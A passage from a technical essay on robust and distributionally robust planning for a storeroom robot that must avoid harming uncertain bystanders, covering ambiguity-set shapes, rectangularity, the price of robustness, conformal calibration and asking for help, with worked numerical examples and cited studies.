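| Estimate alone, 10 observations | 0 | 8.8 | 4.2 | Shortcut |
| Hoeffding ball, 10 observations | 1.05 | 2.5 | 3.0 | Detour |
| Hoeffding ball, 100 observations in the same proportions | 0.33 | 6.8 | 3.5 | Shortcut |
| Bayesian ball, 10 observations | 0.58 | 4.6 | 3.4 | Shortcut |
| RSVF's requirement, 10 observations | – | 5.6 | 3.7 | Shortcut |

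The Hoeffding radius becomes nearly useless in larger rooms. With 20 places and ten observations, it is 1.96, which rules out almost nothing. Reducing it to 0.33 would take about 350 observations in each place, or 7,000 in all, compared with 300 for three places. People are unlikely to walk through a storeroom often enough for the robot to collect that many.

### What the tests found

Petrik and Russell set a target of 95 per cent, so a method's guaranteed value should exceed the true value in no more than 5 per cent of data sets. Their simplest test had one state leading to five others with known values, and they simulated 200 data sets of each size. The Hoeffding and Bayesian guarantees never failed, while RSVF's failed about 5 per cent of the time, which is the most the target allows.

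They also tested two full MDPs: RiverSwim, a standard benchmark in which an agent swims against a current, and a model of a manager controlling a growing population. None of the three methods failed on either, which means that the guaranteed values were lower than they had to be. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), Russel and Petrik found that RSVF's bounds for the population model were almost twice as tight as the Bayesian ball's. They attributed the remaining conservatism to splitting δ across all the states, approximations in building the sets, and rectangularity.

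An RSVF set works only for the value function it was built for. If the designer later finds that the crates also hurt people who stay behind the shelves, the limit on the probability of going east does not protect those people, and the robot has to build a new set. Unlike the Hoeffding guarantee, the Bayesian guarantees also depend on the prior.

The shape of the ball can matter more than its size. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, weighted each outcome so that the ball is narrow where an error would reduce the return a lot and wide where it would reduce it little. In RiverSwim, at 95 per cent confidence, this raised the guaranteed return of the Bayesian L1 ball from 2,278 to 21,591. They also tried L∞ balls, which limit the error in each outcome's probability separately, and found that weights raised the guaranteed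 return of an L∞ Hoeffding ball from 490 to 7,156. They expect L∞ balls to work better than L1 balls when most outcomes have the same value and a few have very different values. Harm to bystanders often fits this pattern, since a blocked door may cut off only one of the places a person might go.

These radii all come from a required probability, though a designer can also tune the radius by how well the robot performs.

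### Distributionally robust MDPs

An ordinary robust MDP treats all members of the set alike, even if the designer knows that most people head west. Xu and Mannor developed distributionally robust MDPs to use such partial knowledge. Their set contains probability distributions over the unknown parameters, and the planner maximises expected reward under the worst distribution. This amounts to using a credal set over bystander models inside an MDP. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and their Connection to Risk Measures* (2020) places a version of this method between the Bayesian and robust approaches.

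Designers usually limit the set in one of three ways. They can fix some averages, such as the share of people who head west, or include every distribution within a certain divergence of an estimate, or include every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of it. The best-known divergence, due to Kullback and Leibler, is

Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / p̂(x) )

If the estimate p̂ gives an outcome probability zero and p does not, the divergence is infinite. So if nobody in the records has headed for the fire hatch, a divergence ball of any finite radius excludes every distribution in which someone might.

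The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. Suppose the hatch is 1 metre from the east door, the two doors are 10 metres apart, and the radius is 0.1 metres. The set then allows 0.1 of probability to move from the east door to the hatch, but only 0.01 to move from the west door to the east one. This suits an agent that may not have seen every kind of bystander, as long as the unseen goals lie near the familiar ones. However, *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes Wasserstein balls as computationally more challenging than the alternatives. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (Chen, Yu and Haskell, 2018) shows that, under mild conditions, planning remains tractable with sets that combine averages and statistical distances.

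Some of these sets are equivalent to familiar attitudes to risk. For instance, the average over the worst quarter of outcomes equals the lowest expected value when no outcome's probability may exceed four times its estimate. With the ten observations above, this limit allows the probability of going east to rise from 0.10 to 0.40, which makes the shortcut worth 5.2.

The standard theory also assumes that the unknown parameters are drawn again at every step, independently of earlier draws, as if a new person took over each time. This fits a busy corridor better than a single bystander. Grand-Clément proves that, under this assumption, only the average transition probabilities matter, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP.

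The standard theory can be too optimistic because a real person keeps the same goal instead of drawing a new one at random before every step. Suppose a person steps east with probability 0.95 if they want the east door and 0.05 if they want the west door, and that they want the east door with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If the goal is redrawn before every step, the probability of a step east is at most 0.6·0.95 + 0.4·0.05 = 0.59, and the probability of three in a row is at most 0.59³, or about 0.21. If the person keeps one goal, the probability of three in a row can be as high as 0.51. A robot that relied on the standard theory would underestimate by more than half the chance that somebody walks all the way to a blocked east door. The alternative is to draw the parameters once and keep them, but Grand-Clément notes that this problem is generally intractable even with a single known distribution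 over two models.

### How a rectangular set invents an impossible bystander

Rectangularity causes the opposite error. Suppose a person turns west or east at a junction between the shelves, and again at a second junction. The robot's plan earns 10 but leaves crates in a recess, where they do 12 units of harm. The person reaches the recess only by turning west and then east. There are two bystander models, both with λ = 3.

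| Bystander | Turns west first | Then turns east | Reaches the recess | Value of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the west door | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 9.43 |
| Wants the east door | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 9.43 |
| Worst case over a rectangular set | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9025 | −0.83 |

The robust Bellman equation is solved backwards, starting at the second junction. The least favourable person there wants the east door, so the plan is worth 10 − 12·0.95 = −1.4. At the first junction, the least favourable person wants the west door, so the plan is worth 0.95·(−1.4) + 0.05·10 = −0.83. The robot therefore waits, to protect somebody who wants the west door at the first junction and the east door at the second. The risk is 19 times lower for either person in its original list.

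The same thing can happen to the harm term. If a plan first blocks the east door and later hinders the west one, a rectangular set can add the two harms, 12 and 4, for a total of 16 units, even though nobody on the list wants to use both doors.

This error arises when harm requires a sequence of choices that no single goal explains. If the person instead reached the recess by turning east twice, the worst case would be 0.9025 with or without rectangularity, because somebody who wants the east door would go there. People sometimes change their minds, and a designer may want to allow for that, but a rectangular set allows it at every step and always in the direction that makes the plan look worst.

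Grand-Clément shows that if the transition probabilities may change at every step, after the current state is known, then any set gives the same worst case as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Such changes also remove the benefit of learning. In one of his examples, retold for the storeroom, a person always uses the same door, but the robot does not know which of the two it is. In each round, the robot clears one door and earns 1 if it picks the right one. With γ = 0.9 and two time steps per round, a robot that tosses a coin every time has an expected discounted total of 2.37, while one that guesses once and remembers the result has 4.29. If the person could switch doors in every round, remembering would be useless and tossing a coin would be the best policy.

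### Sets that keep the bystander's goal fixed

No shape of ambiguity set preserves the robust Bellman equation for people with fixed goals. Grand-Clément proves that the equation gives the correct worst case for all rewards, discount factors and starting points only if the set, together with all averages of its members, is s-rectangular.

The simplest alternative is to keep the original list of goal and λ pairs. The robot computes a plan's value under each pair and takes the lowest, so the six pairs used earlier need six ordinary calculations. In the two-junction example, this gives the correct value of 9.43. Finding the best plan is harder. With three actions and 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion plans that always take the same action in the same state, and the best plan may also need to remember what the person has done. For a continuous set of models, even finding the worst case for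 one fixed plan is NP-hard in general.

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) introduced sets with a budget, in which the person follows a standard model except on at most K occasions. Suppose somebody normally heads west and can reach a hazard only by turning west, east, west and east again. A rectangular set gives this route a probability of 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. With K = 1, the person can be diverted only once, so the probability falls to 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 0.04. But a budget of one does not help in the two-junction example, where a single diversion is enough.

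The later k-rectangular sets are more general. As *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) explains, Mannor and colleagues defined them by limiting how many different sets of future possibilities can remain once part of the uncertainty has been resolved. With two goals, at most three sets can remain: the person wants the west door, the person wants the east door, or either is still possible. The planner adds a label to the state recording which of these holds. This makes the problem at most k times larger, and the Bellman equation works again. At the second junction, the label would stop the planner from switching goals.

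The method assumes that the robot observes the transition probabilities. A real robot sees only that the person turned west, which people with either goal may do, so it cannot determine the label from that move. Grand-Clément considers this an important limitation. Also, k can become very large, and it is unclear how to extend the method to tasks with no fixed end.

In r-rectangular sets, the transition probabilities in all states are mixtures of r shared distributions. Grand-Clément shows that if rewards do not depend on the next state, the worst case is the same as for the corresponding rectangular set. The robot is therefore just as cautious with either set, even though the shared distributions seem to link the person's behaviour across states. If rewards do depend on the next state, evaluating a plan is NP-hard even with r = 1.

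Another approach sets one limit on the combined error across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies a single ball around the full table of transition probabilities. A rectangular set that contains this ball also has corners, where every estimate is wrong by the maximum amount at once, and in high dimensions the corners hold nearly all of the set's volume. A ball fills 52 per cent of the smallest cube that contains it in three dimensions, but only 0.25 per cent in ten.

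Kumar and colleagues show that the general NP-hardness proof does not apply to these balls. They split the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the allowance between states, and derive a method for finding the worst case that clearly outperformed brute-force search in their experiments. To improve the plan, they point to policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises its worst-case value. Each adjustment requires finding the worst case again, and the number of adjustments grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the accepted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many.

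A shared allowance makes the robot less cautious, but it does not represent a fixed goal. Suppose the estimate for each turn is 0.5 and the allowance permits a shift of 0.2 at one junction. A rectangular set allows that shift at both junctions, so the probability of turning west and then east can reach 0.7², or 0.49. With a shared allowance measured by the sum of squares, the worst case is a shift of 0.14 at each junction, which lowers the probability to 0.41 but still has the imagined person leaning west first and east second.

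*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reintroduces learning by converting any learning algorithm with sublinear regret into an optimal plan for the worst case over a non-rectangular set. Regret is the total reward lost by not knowing the true model from the start, and it is sublinear if the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. This approach suits people with fixed goals, since the robot can gradually find out which goal it faces. However, the result concerns the average reward over an endless run, which gives no weight to harm done while the robot is still learning. That criterion would be reasonable for a colleague who uses the storeroom every day, but not for a visitor who comes once.

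The same paper reports progress on the case where the designer knows how people move but not how much each outcome matters to them. In this case, linked uncertainty about rewards acts like a penalty on how often the robot visits each state, and policy gradient methods converge. For linked uncertainty about transitions, some methods now find the exact worst case, but they require significant computation.

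A storeroom robot with a short list of bystander models can first check a plan quickly with the robust Bellman equation, using a rectangular set that contains the whole list. The resulting value is never higher than the plan's true worst-case value over the list, so a plan that passes is acceptable under every model on it. If a plan fails, as the two-junction plan does with −0.83, the robot can evaluate it more accurately under each model separately before deciding to wait.

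## Choosing how large the set should be

Including a hypothesis in the set protects somebody if it is true, but may make the robot less useful if it is false. In the storeroom, the shortcut has an expected value of 8.12. A set that makes the robot take the detour reduces this by 1.92, and a set that makes it wait reduces it to zero. If the robot adds hypotheses in order of probability and follows the worst-case rule, its plan changes as follows.

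| Latest hypothesis added | Probability covered | Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is there | 0.70 | Shortcut | 8.12 |
| Someone wants the west door | 0.85 | Shortcut | 8.12 |
| Someone wants the east door | 0.99 | Detour | 6.20 |
| Any movement of the crates would hurt someone | 1.00 | Wait | 0 |

A graph of usefulness against protection would therefore look like a staircase. Usefulness stays level until the east door enters the set, then drops by 1.92 units, and drops by another 6.20 at the end. With the first drop, coverage rises by 14 percentage points, a loss of about 0.14 units per point. With the second, it rises by only one point, so the loss per point is about 45 times as large.

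The size of the set makes no difference between the drops. *Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a planning problem. Small ambiguity sets left the ranking of the plans unchanged and so gave no protection, and enlarging the sets beyond a middle range added less and less protection.

### Testing one hypothesis at a time

Only some hypotheses change the plan, so a designer can judge each one by its effect on the plan as well as its probability.

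1. Add the hypothesis and recompute the plan. If the plan stays the same, the hypothesis costs nothing and can stay in the set.
2. If the plan changes, find every hypothesis under which the new plan does better than the old one. Multiply each gain by its probability and add them up.
3. Do the same for the losses under the other hypotheses.
4. Divide the expected loss by the expected gain. Adding the hypothesis makes sense only if the designer gives the gain at least that many times the weight of the loss.

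| Hypothesis added | Change of plan | Gain if true | Expected gain | Expected loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West door | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| East door | Shortcut to detour | 9 | 1.26 | 3.18 | 2.5 |
| Any movement | Detour to waiting | 13 | 0.13 | 6.33 | 49 |

A designer who uses a ratio of 1 is maximising expected value, and would leave out both of the last two hypotheses. A designer willing to accept ten units of expected loss for each unit of expected gain would protect the person who wants the east door but would not wait. The figure of ten is a moral judgement, but the storeroom's staff could discuss it much more easily than a threshold of 0.0069.

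The test still needs probabilities, but it is less sensitive to them than a threshold is. If the last hypothesis has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, its ratio falls to about 24, still well above ten. Dividing the east-door hypothesis among fourteen employees has no effect either, because adding the first employee already changes the plan and the gains for the other thirteen count in the same sum.

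Testing hypotheses one at a time is also safe under the worst-case rule. If no hypothesis changes the plan when added alone, adding them all together won't change it either. The current plan's worst case over the larger set comes from either the old set or one of the new hypotheses, and in either case every rival plan's worst case was already at least as bad. But once the plan changes, the designer has to repeat the tests, because a hatch that only the detour would block, for example, is irrelevant until the robot switches to the detour.

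### The price of robustness

*The Price of Robustness*, a 2004 paper by the operations researchers Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, is the source of the usual name for what the robot gives up. It reduces this loss with a budget, which limits how many uncertain quantities can take bad values at once. This suits the storeroom with 20 hiding places, each with a 0.04 chance of containing someone. Suppose a plan earns 10 and does 3 units of harm to each person present. If all 20 places could be full, the plan's worst case is −50. With a budget of three people, it is 1. The chance that more than three people are there is only about 0.7 per cent if the places are independent, but may be much higher if people arrive in groups.

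Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, bound the price for a broad class of convex problems. They compare the cost that a robust plan guarantees with the lowest cost possible for somebody who knew the truth. If the truth lies in the set, the difference is at most

2 × (radius of the set) × (sensitivity of the outcome to prediction errors)

A designer can sacrifice less performance for robustness by predicting people better, which allows an uncertainty set with a smaller radius, or by measuring errors by how much they affect the decision.

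Zhao and colleagues also derive the loss per unit of added coverage when the uncertainty affects only the objective. It equals the loss per unit of added radius, divided by the density of prediction errors at the edge of the set. Large errors are usually rare, so this density is low in the tail and the last few points of coverage bring large losses. If errors follow an exponential distribution and each unit of radius adds the same loss, an extra point of coverage adds ten times as much loss at 99 per cent as at 90 per cent.

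Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, think the designer should see the whole curve before choosing a point on it. Their method finds the plans that maximise

w × (performance under the nominal model) + (1 − w) × (worst-case performance)

for every weight w between 0 and 1 in a single computation. If the nominal model is the storeroom's base prior, this sum equals the lower expectation of a contamination set with ε = 1 − w, so choosing w amounts to choosing ε.

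They demonstrate the method on a machine whose running cost rises and becomes less predictable as it wears out. At each stage, the operator either keeps it running or pays to replace it. The plan with the lowest nominal cost has a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. For the plan with the lowest worst-case cost, the nominal cost is 18.76 and the worst-case cost is 25.68. Moving from the first plan to the second, which are the two ends of the curve, raises the nominal cost and lowers the worst-case cost by about 12 per cent each.

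The method works when only the rewards are uncertain, as for a robot that knows how people move but not how much a blocked door would hurt them. When transition probabilities are uncertain too, the best compromise may depend on how the robot reached its current state. If the nominal model rules out the route the robot took, only the worst case matters for its next action, so it should act cautiously. If it reached the same state by a route the nominal model allows, it should give some weight to the nominal reward and may take a risk. Xu and Mannor conclude that this problem is generally intractable.

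A designer who would rather not choose a single size can use several. *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) represents the uncertainty with a sequence of nested sets, each with its own confidence level.

### Tuning on results

Designers can also choose the size by trying several and testing the resulting plans on fresh data. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (Gotoh, Kim and Lim, 2017) compares sizes by the mean and variance of the reward on data not used for planning, and shows that designers can approximate this comparison by resampling the data they have. A little robustness reduces the variance considerably, while its effect on the mean is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

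The reason is that the mean changes little near its maximum, so a small change from the plan with the highest mean barely lowers it, while the variance can start falling immediately. The storeroom has only three plans, so the robot can't make a small change. Moving from the shortcut to the detour lowers the variance of the robot's value by 72 per cent, from 20.6 to 5.8, but also lowers the mean by 24 per cent. The detour is still a better trade-off than waiting, which reduces both the variance and the value to zero.

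Gotoh and colleagues warn that a fixed confidence level, such as 90 per cent, can produce very conservative plans because it is chosen without regard to the data or the objective. Tuning the set's size on results avoids this but does not guarantee coverage. For example, if nobody in the records was ever hurt by moving crates, the results give no reason to protect someone who would be.

The best size also depends on the criterion used to compare plans. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) tested plans against the full range of possible probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, a set size of 0.36 gave the highest minimum performance, so making the set larger than that did not improve even the worst result. But plans that ignored the ambiguity had the best average performance when all the possible probabilities were weighted equally.

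### Starting from a required result

Designers sometimes know what the robot must achieve better than they know how uncertain it should be. *From Optimization to Satisficing* (2026), a study of selling under uncertain demand, points out that robust methods are highly sensitive to the size and structure of the ambiguity set. It sets a revenue target instead, an approach called robust satisficing. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), the designer chooses an anticipated cost instead of a radius. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) explains that classical robust problems can be posed as finding the largest uncertainty set that still meets the target. One version in *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) picks the action that keeps meeting the target under the largest disturbance.

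In the storeroom, we can measure the size of the set by its probability. The largest set for each plan then contains every hypothesis under which the plan reaches the required value.

| Required value | Shortcut | Detour | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0 | Shortcut |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0 | Detour |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1 | Wait |

Any required value above 0 and up to 3 leads to the detour. However, this version considers only the probability of falling short, not the size of the shortfall. At a required value of 5, the detour falls short by 2 units if someone wants the west door, and the shortcut falls short by 7 if someone wants the east door, but this difference doesn't affect the choice.

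Zhao and colleagues use a version that takes the size of the miss into account. It looks for the plan with the smallest "fragility" k such that

shortfall from the target ≤ k × (distance from the prediction)

holds for every possible outcome. The designer no longer has to draw a boundary around the set, but does have to define distance. Suppose the prediction is an empty room, and the distance to a hypothesis is the logarithm of how many times less probable it is. With a target of 3, the fragility is 3.1 for the shortcut and 3.8 for the detour, so the robot blocks the east door. The detour loses because of the hypothesis that any movement would hurt someone, which is far from the prediction but still counts. A target therefore replaces the choice of size with a choice of distance, and it is not obvious that the second is easier.

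Zhao and colleagues show how to convert a coverage level into a matching target, and back, for problems where the uncertainty affects only the objective and some further conditions hold. In their test on a packing problem, the relation between the two had steps, much as in the storeroom example.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sizes a set so that it contains the truth with a chosen probability, even if the robot's predictor is poor. Zhao and colleagues describe the standard version, which works as follows for a robot that predicts people's intents.

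1. Fix a predictor that gives every possible intent a probability.
2. Take n past cases that the predictor has not learned from. Score each case by 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to what the person really wanted.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. This is the cut-off score.
4. For a new person, include every intent whose score is no higher than the cut-off score.

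Suppose the robot has records of 19 people and δ is 0.1, so it takes the 18th score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every intent with a predicted probability of at least 0.15. For a new person with predicted probabilities of 0.70 for the west door, 0.22 for the east door and 0.08 for staying put, the robot keeps both doors in the set and takes the detour.

The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If the new case is exchangeable with the n recorded ones, meaning that their order carries no information, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions. With 19 records, for example, the chance that it falls in one of the first 18 of the 20 positions is 0.9. With fewer than nine records, a 90 per cent cutoff would have to lie above every recorded score, so the set has to include everything. Coverage of 95 per cent requires at least 19 records, and 99 per cent requires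 at least 99.

A plan that is acceptable under every intent in the set is then acceptable for the actual person with probability at least 1 − δ. But this probability is an average over people and possible sets of records. If nine visitors in ten want the west door and the tenth wants the east door, a set that always covers the nine and never covers the tenth has 90 per cent coverage. No method can guarantee coverage in every situation without further assumptions or trivially large sets. The designer can protect people who want the east door by calculating a separate cut-off from their visits alone, although this requires at least nine such visits for 90 per cent coverage.

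The set's true coverage also depends on which records happened to be collected. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, the true coverage of a set based on 19 records varies around 90 per cent with a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 999 records, the standard deviation falls to about 0.9 percentage points.

### Asking only when the answer matters

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. Its system, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), keeps every intent that scores above a cut-off and works out the best action for each. If all the intents call for the same action, the robot acts. If they call for different actions, it asks the person what they want. For example, a robot that can't tell whether a carrot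 belongs with "vegetables" or "produce" doesn't need to ask if both go in the same bin. The west-door hypothesis can stay in the set for the same reason, because it does not change the plan.

RCIP chooses the cut-off and a setting that controls how evenly the predictor spreads its confidence. Lidard and colleagues tried 2,000 cut-offs and five settings on 400 calibration cases. They kept the combinations for which a statistical test ruled out an error rate above the limit, with at most a 1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting any of them. An error means that the right action is missing from the set. The designer can limit how often RCIP asks for help in the same way, though sometimes no combination satisfies both limits.

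They tested the system on four tasks:

- Hallways: a simulated robot car and a simulated human driver have to pass through five hallways, each one car wide, without colliding.
- Household: a simulated robot moves around a cluttered home with a person who is fetching objects, and has to stay at least a metre away.
- One-arm sorting: a real robot arm works out how a person is sorting objects into three bins.
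- Two-arm sorting: a pair of real arms puts an object into one of five bins, and any combination of bins may be acceptable to the person.

The error limit was 15 per cent for the first two tasks and 25 per cent for the sorting tasks. KnowNo, an earlier conformal method, adjusts only the cut-off.

| Task | RCIP: success | RCIP: asks | KnowNo: success | KnowNo: asks | Never asks: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
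| Hallways | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Household | 86% | 0% | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| One-arm sorting | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Two-arm sorting | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

RCIP asked for help less often than KnowNo and succeeded about as often, but it still asked most of the time in the sorting tasks. The household result is puzzling, because a robot that never needs to ask should do no better than one that isn't allowed to. In the hallway task, as Lidard and colleagues improved the predictor, the rate of asking fell from 27 to 4 per cent and then to zero, while success stayed at 86 per cent or higher. With a poor predictor, the robot thus burdens people with more questions instead of making more errors.

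The guarantee covers the choice of action but not its execution. The robot completed only 67 per cent of 30 trials of the two-arm task, although it chose correctly in 75 per cent of the full test. The method also assumes that the list of possible intents is finite and that the person can explain what they want.

### When people react to the robot

Conformal guarantees weaken when the robot's behaviour changes the cases it meets. Suppose the robot calibrates its set at 90 per cent on records from before it arrived. Its crates then lead one visitor in five to do something that is not in the records and that the set does not cover. Coverage falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Collecting new records while the robot works helps, but the new set may change the robot's plan, and people's reactions may then change again.

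A robot affects its own data even if it only asks questions, because each answer changes what happens next. Lidard and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences in which the robot has acted correctly at every earlier step. They score each sequence by the predictor's lowest confidence in the true intent at any step. If that confidence meets the cut-off, the confidence at every other step does too, so the error limit applies to the entire task.

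If the robot takes a wrong action, it enters a situation that the calibration sequences do not represent. The probability of this is at most the error limit, so the designer has to add the error limit to every other limit. For example, with an error limit of 15 per cent and a limit of 30 per cent on asking, the robot may ask in up to 45 per cent of tasks. To keep the true rate of asking at or below 30 per cent, the designer has to calibrate with an asking limit of 15 per cent. This correction does not account for people who change their habits after working with the robot for a month.

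### Sizing a set over somebody's objective

The robot often has no record of what people wanted, only of what they did. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, adapt conformal calibration to this case. They represent an objective by a list of weights, such as the costs a driver assigns to different streets, and proceed in three steps:

1. Estimate one set of weights from part of the data.
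2. For each decision in the rest of the data, find the weights closest to the estimate that would make that decision optimal, and record the angle between the two.
3. Choose an angle large enough to cover the required share of these decisions. The uncertainty set contains all weights within that angle of the estimate.

One of their examples shows why a single estimate can be dangerous. The best-fitting weights give a range of decisions equal value, so a planner that relies on them picks among these at random. Some of these decisions are very poor under the true weights, and in one version the average loss is 35 units. With a set around the same estimate, the planner always picks the best decision, so the loss is zero.

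They also simulated 1,000 decision-makers with slightly different views of the true weights. Planning against the set reduced the loss under the true weights by 20 to 30 per cent in a route-finding problem and by 40 to 57 per cent in a packing problem, compared with using a single estimate. Performance improved quickly as the required share rose to about 50 per cent, then levelled off or became slightly worse. Planning against the set did not help when there were only 160 decisions to learn from.

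The guarantee has an important gap when it is used to protect bystanders. With the chosen probability, the set contains an objective that explains the next person's decision, but the person's true objective may lie further from the estimate, outside the set. Lin and colleagues also fix the overall scale of the weights, which behaviour does not reveal. The method can therefore help the robot predict where people will go, but the designer still has to decide how much it matters if they can't get there.

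### Asking, watching or accepting the cautious plan

A robot with a wide set can try to shrink it before accepting the cautious plan that follows from it. Suppose the storeroom robot guards against the first three hypotheses and can call out one question before it moves. Anyone present answers truthfully, and the robot treats silence as a "no". It then applies the worst-case rule to the hypotheses that remain.

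| Question | Expected value | Worst case over the first three hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 3 |
| "Is anybody there?" | 8.30 | 3 |
| "Do you want the west door?" | 7.25 | 7 |
| "Do you want the east door?" | 9.38 | 7 |

The question about the east door is the best one to ask because it separates the hypotheses that call for different plans. Asking it raises the expected value by 3.18 over the detour but by only 1.26 over the shortcut, so a cautious robot should be willing to give up more value to get an answer than a bold robot should.

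Most of this benefit depends on how the robot interprets silence. If it treats silence as no evidence, because the person may be wearing headphones, it still takes the detour even though the room is probably empty, and the expected value of asking falls from 9.38 to 7.28. Lidard and colleagues could assume that a person was there to answer, but a robot that is unsure whether anyone is there has to know how often people fail to respond.

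Watching takes longer but doesn't interrupt anyone. *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2023) describes planning for a robot that expects a person's intent to become clear at some future time. Until then, the robot follows one plan that it can safely continue under every intent, and afterwards it has a separate plan for each. In the main example, a car approaches a pedestrian in the road who may go left or right. If the car commits to one guess when both are equally likely, it has a 50 per cent chance of being on a collision course. If it assumes that the uncertainty will never end, both sides of the road seem blocked and it brakes hard. The contingency plan lets it move forward slowly while keeping both options open.

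Peters and colleagues also model how the pedestrian reacts to the car, instead of treating the pedestrian's path as fixed. To keep the calculation manageable, they assume that the pedestrian acts rationally and has one of only a few possible intents, and that the car can estimate when the true intent will become clear. They model the car's beliefs as fixed until that time and certain afterwards. If the estimated time is too early, the car could give up one of its options too soon.

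In the storeroom, the robot might first push the crates to the middle of the floor, where they block neither door, and watch for anyone heading east. If the delay reduces the value by 1 unit and gives as much information as the best question, the expected value is 8.38, which is slightly better than taking the shortcut at once and much better than taking the detour. If the delay reduces the value by 2 units, a robot that maximises expected value should take the shortcut immediately, but one that would otherwise take the detour should still watch first.

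## When the true bystander is outside the set

The true bystander can be missing from the set because the robot considered the right hypothesis and dropped it, or because the designer never listed it. The designer can limit how likely the robot is to drop the right hypothesis, and the robot can often recover if it does. If the designer never listed the right hypothesis, most of the guarantees described so far do not apply.

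Suppose someone who wants the east door is behind the shelves and the sensor misses them. With the running-total rule at α = 0.1, the robot drops every hypothesis in which someone is present and takes the shortcut. It computes a worst case of 10, but the real value is −2. Bengio and colleagues proved only a limit on how likely this is. With a prior of 0.14, that limit is about 0.71, so it offers little protection.

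The robot can correct this mistake if it keeps updating the hypotheses it has dropped from the set. When the person steps into view, the probability of the east-door hypothesis jumps from 0.019 to 0.467, and it re-enters the set. If the robot has deleted the dropped hypotheses, only "nobody is there" remains. Seeing a person has zero probability under that hypothesis, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The robot should therefore keep every hypothesis in memory and use the threshold only to choose which ones it plans against.

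An unlisted hypothesis has a prior of zero, so no α above zero satisfies the condition for the running-total guarantee. Conformal calibration also needs a list of intents. If a fifth of the recorded visitors wanted something unlisted and the designer asks for 90 per cent coverage, the cut-off score becomes 1. The robot then keeps every listed intent but still leaves out what those visitors wanted. Guarantees that don't depend on a list of goals still hold, such as those from set-based prediction, which needs only a limit on how fast hidden people can move.

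*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) distinguishes "ambiguity", where one model in a set is correct but the agent doesn't know which, from "misspecification", where it's possible that none is correct. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) calls an agent's model correctly specified only if a single setting of its parameters gives the true probabilities for every action the agent can take. A robot's model of visitors could therefore be accurate while the robot waits and still be misspecified, because it is wrong about what they do when the robot moves the crates.

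### Confidence in a wrong model

Suppose a person turns left 60 per cent of the time, and the robot has two models of them. One gives a left turn a probability of 90 per cent and the other gives it 20 per cent. Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the 90 per cent model by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each right turn divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8. On average, each observation changes the logarithm of the odds by

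0.6·ln 4.5 − 0.4·ln 8 ≈ 0.07 nats

A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, so a gain of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If the two models start out equally probable and the robot sees 60 left turns in 100, the odds are about 1,170 to 1 in favour of the 90 per cent model. A running-total threshold of 0.0069 then drops the other model, and the robot plans against only the 90 per cent model, which is wrong.

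The robot would also be confident if the count differed from 60, but possibly in the other model.

| Left turns in 100 | Favoured model | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20 per cent | 52,000 to 1 |
| 58 | 20 per cent | 1.1 to 1 |
| 60 | 90 per cent | 1,170 to 1 |
| 65 | 90 per cent | 70 billion to 1 |

The evidence favours the 20 per cent model in about 38 per cent of runs of this length. In about 93 per cent of runs, the odds favour one of the two wrong models by more than 30 to 1.

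This confidence affects the robot's plan. Suppose a left turn leads to the west door and a right turn to the east door, with the usual harms of 4 units for the detour and 12 for the shortcut.

| Models in the set | Worst case of shortcut | Worst case of detour | Choice | Real value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.4 | 3.4 | Detour | 4.6 |
| 90 per cent only | 8.8 | 3.4 | Shortcut | 5.2 |
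| 20 per cent only | 0.4 | 6.2 | Detour | 4.6 |

The real value is above the computed worst case, as it should be, when the robot uses both models, but below it when the robot uses either model alone. Both models are wrong, but using both protects the person because the true figure of 60 per cent lies between theirs. The robot loses this protection when learning leaves it with only one model.

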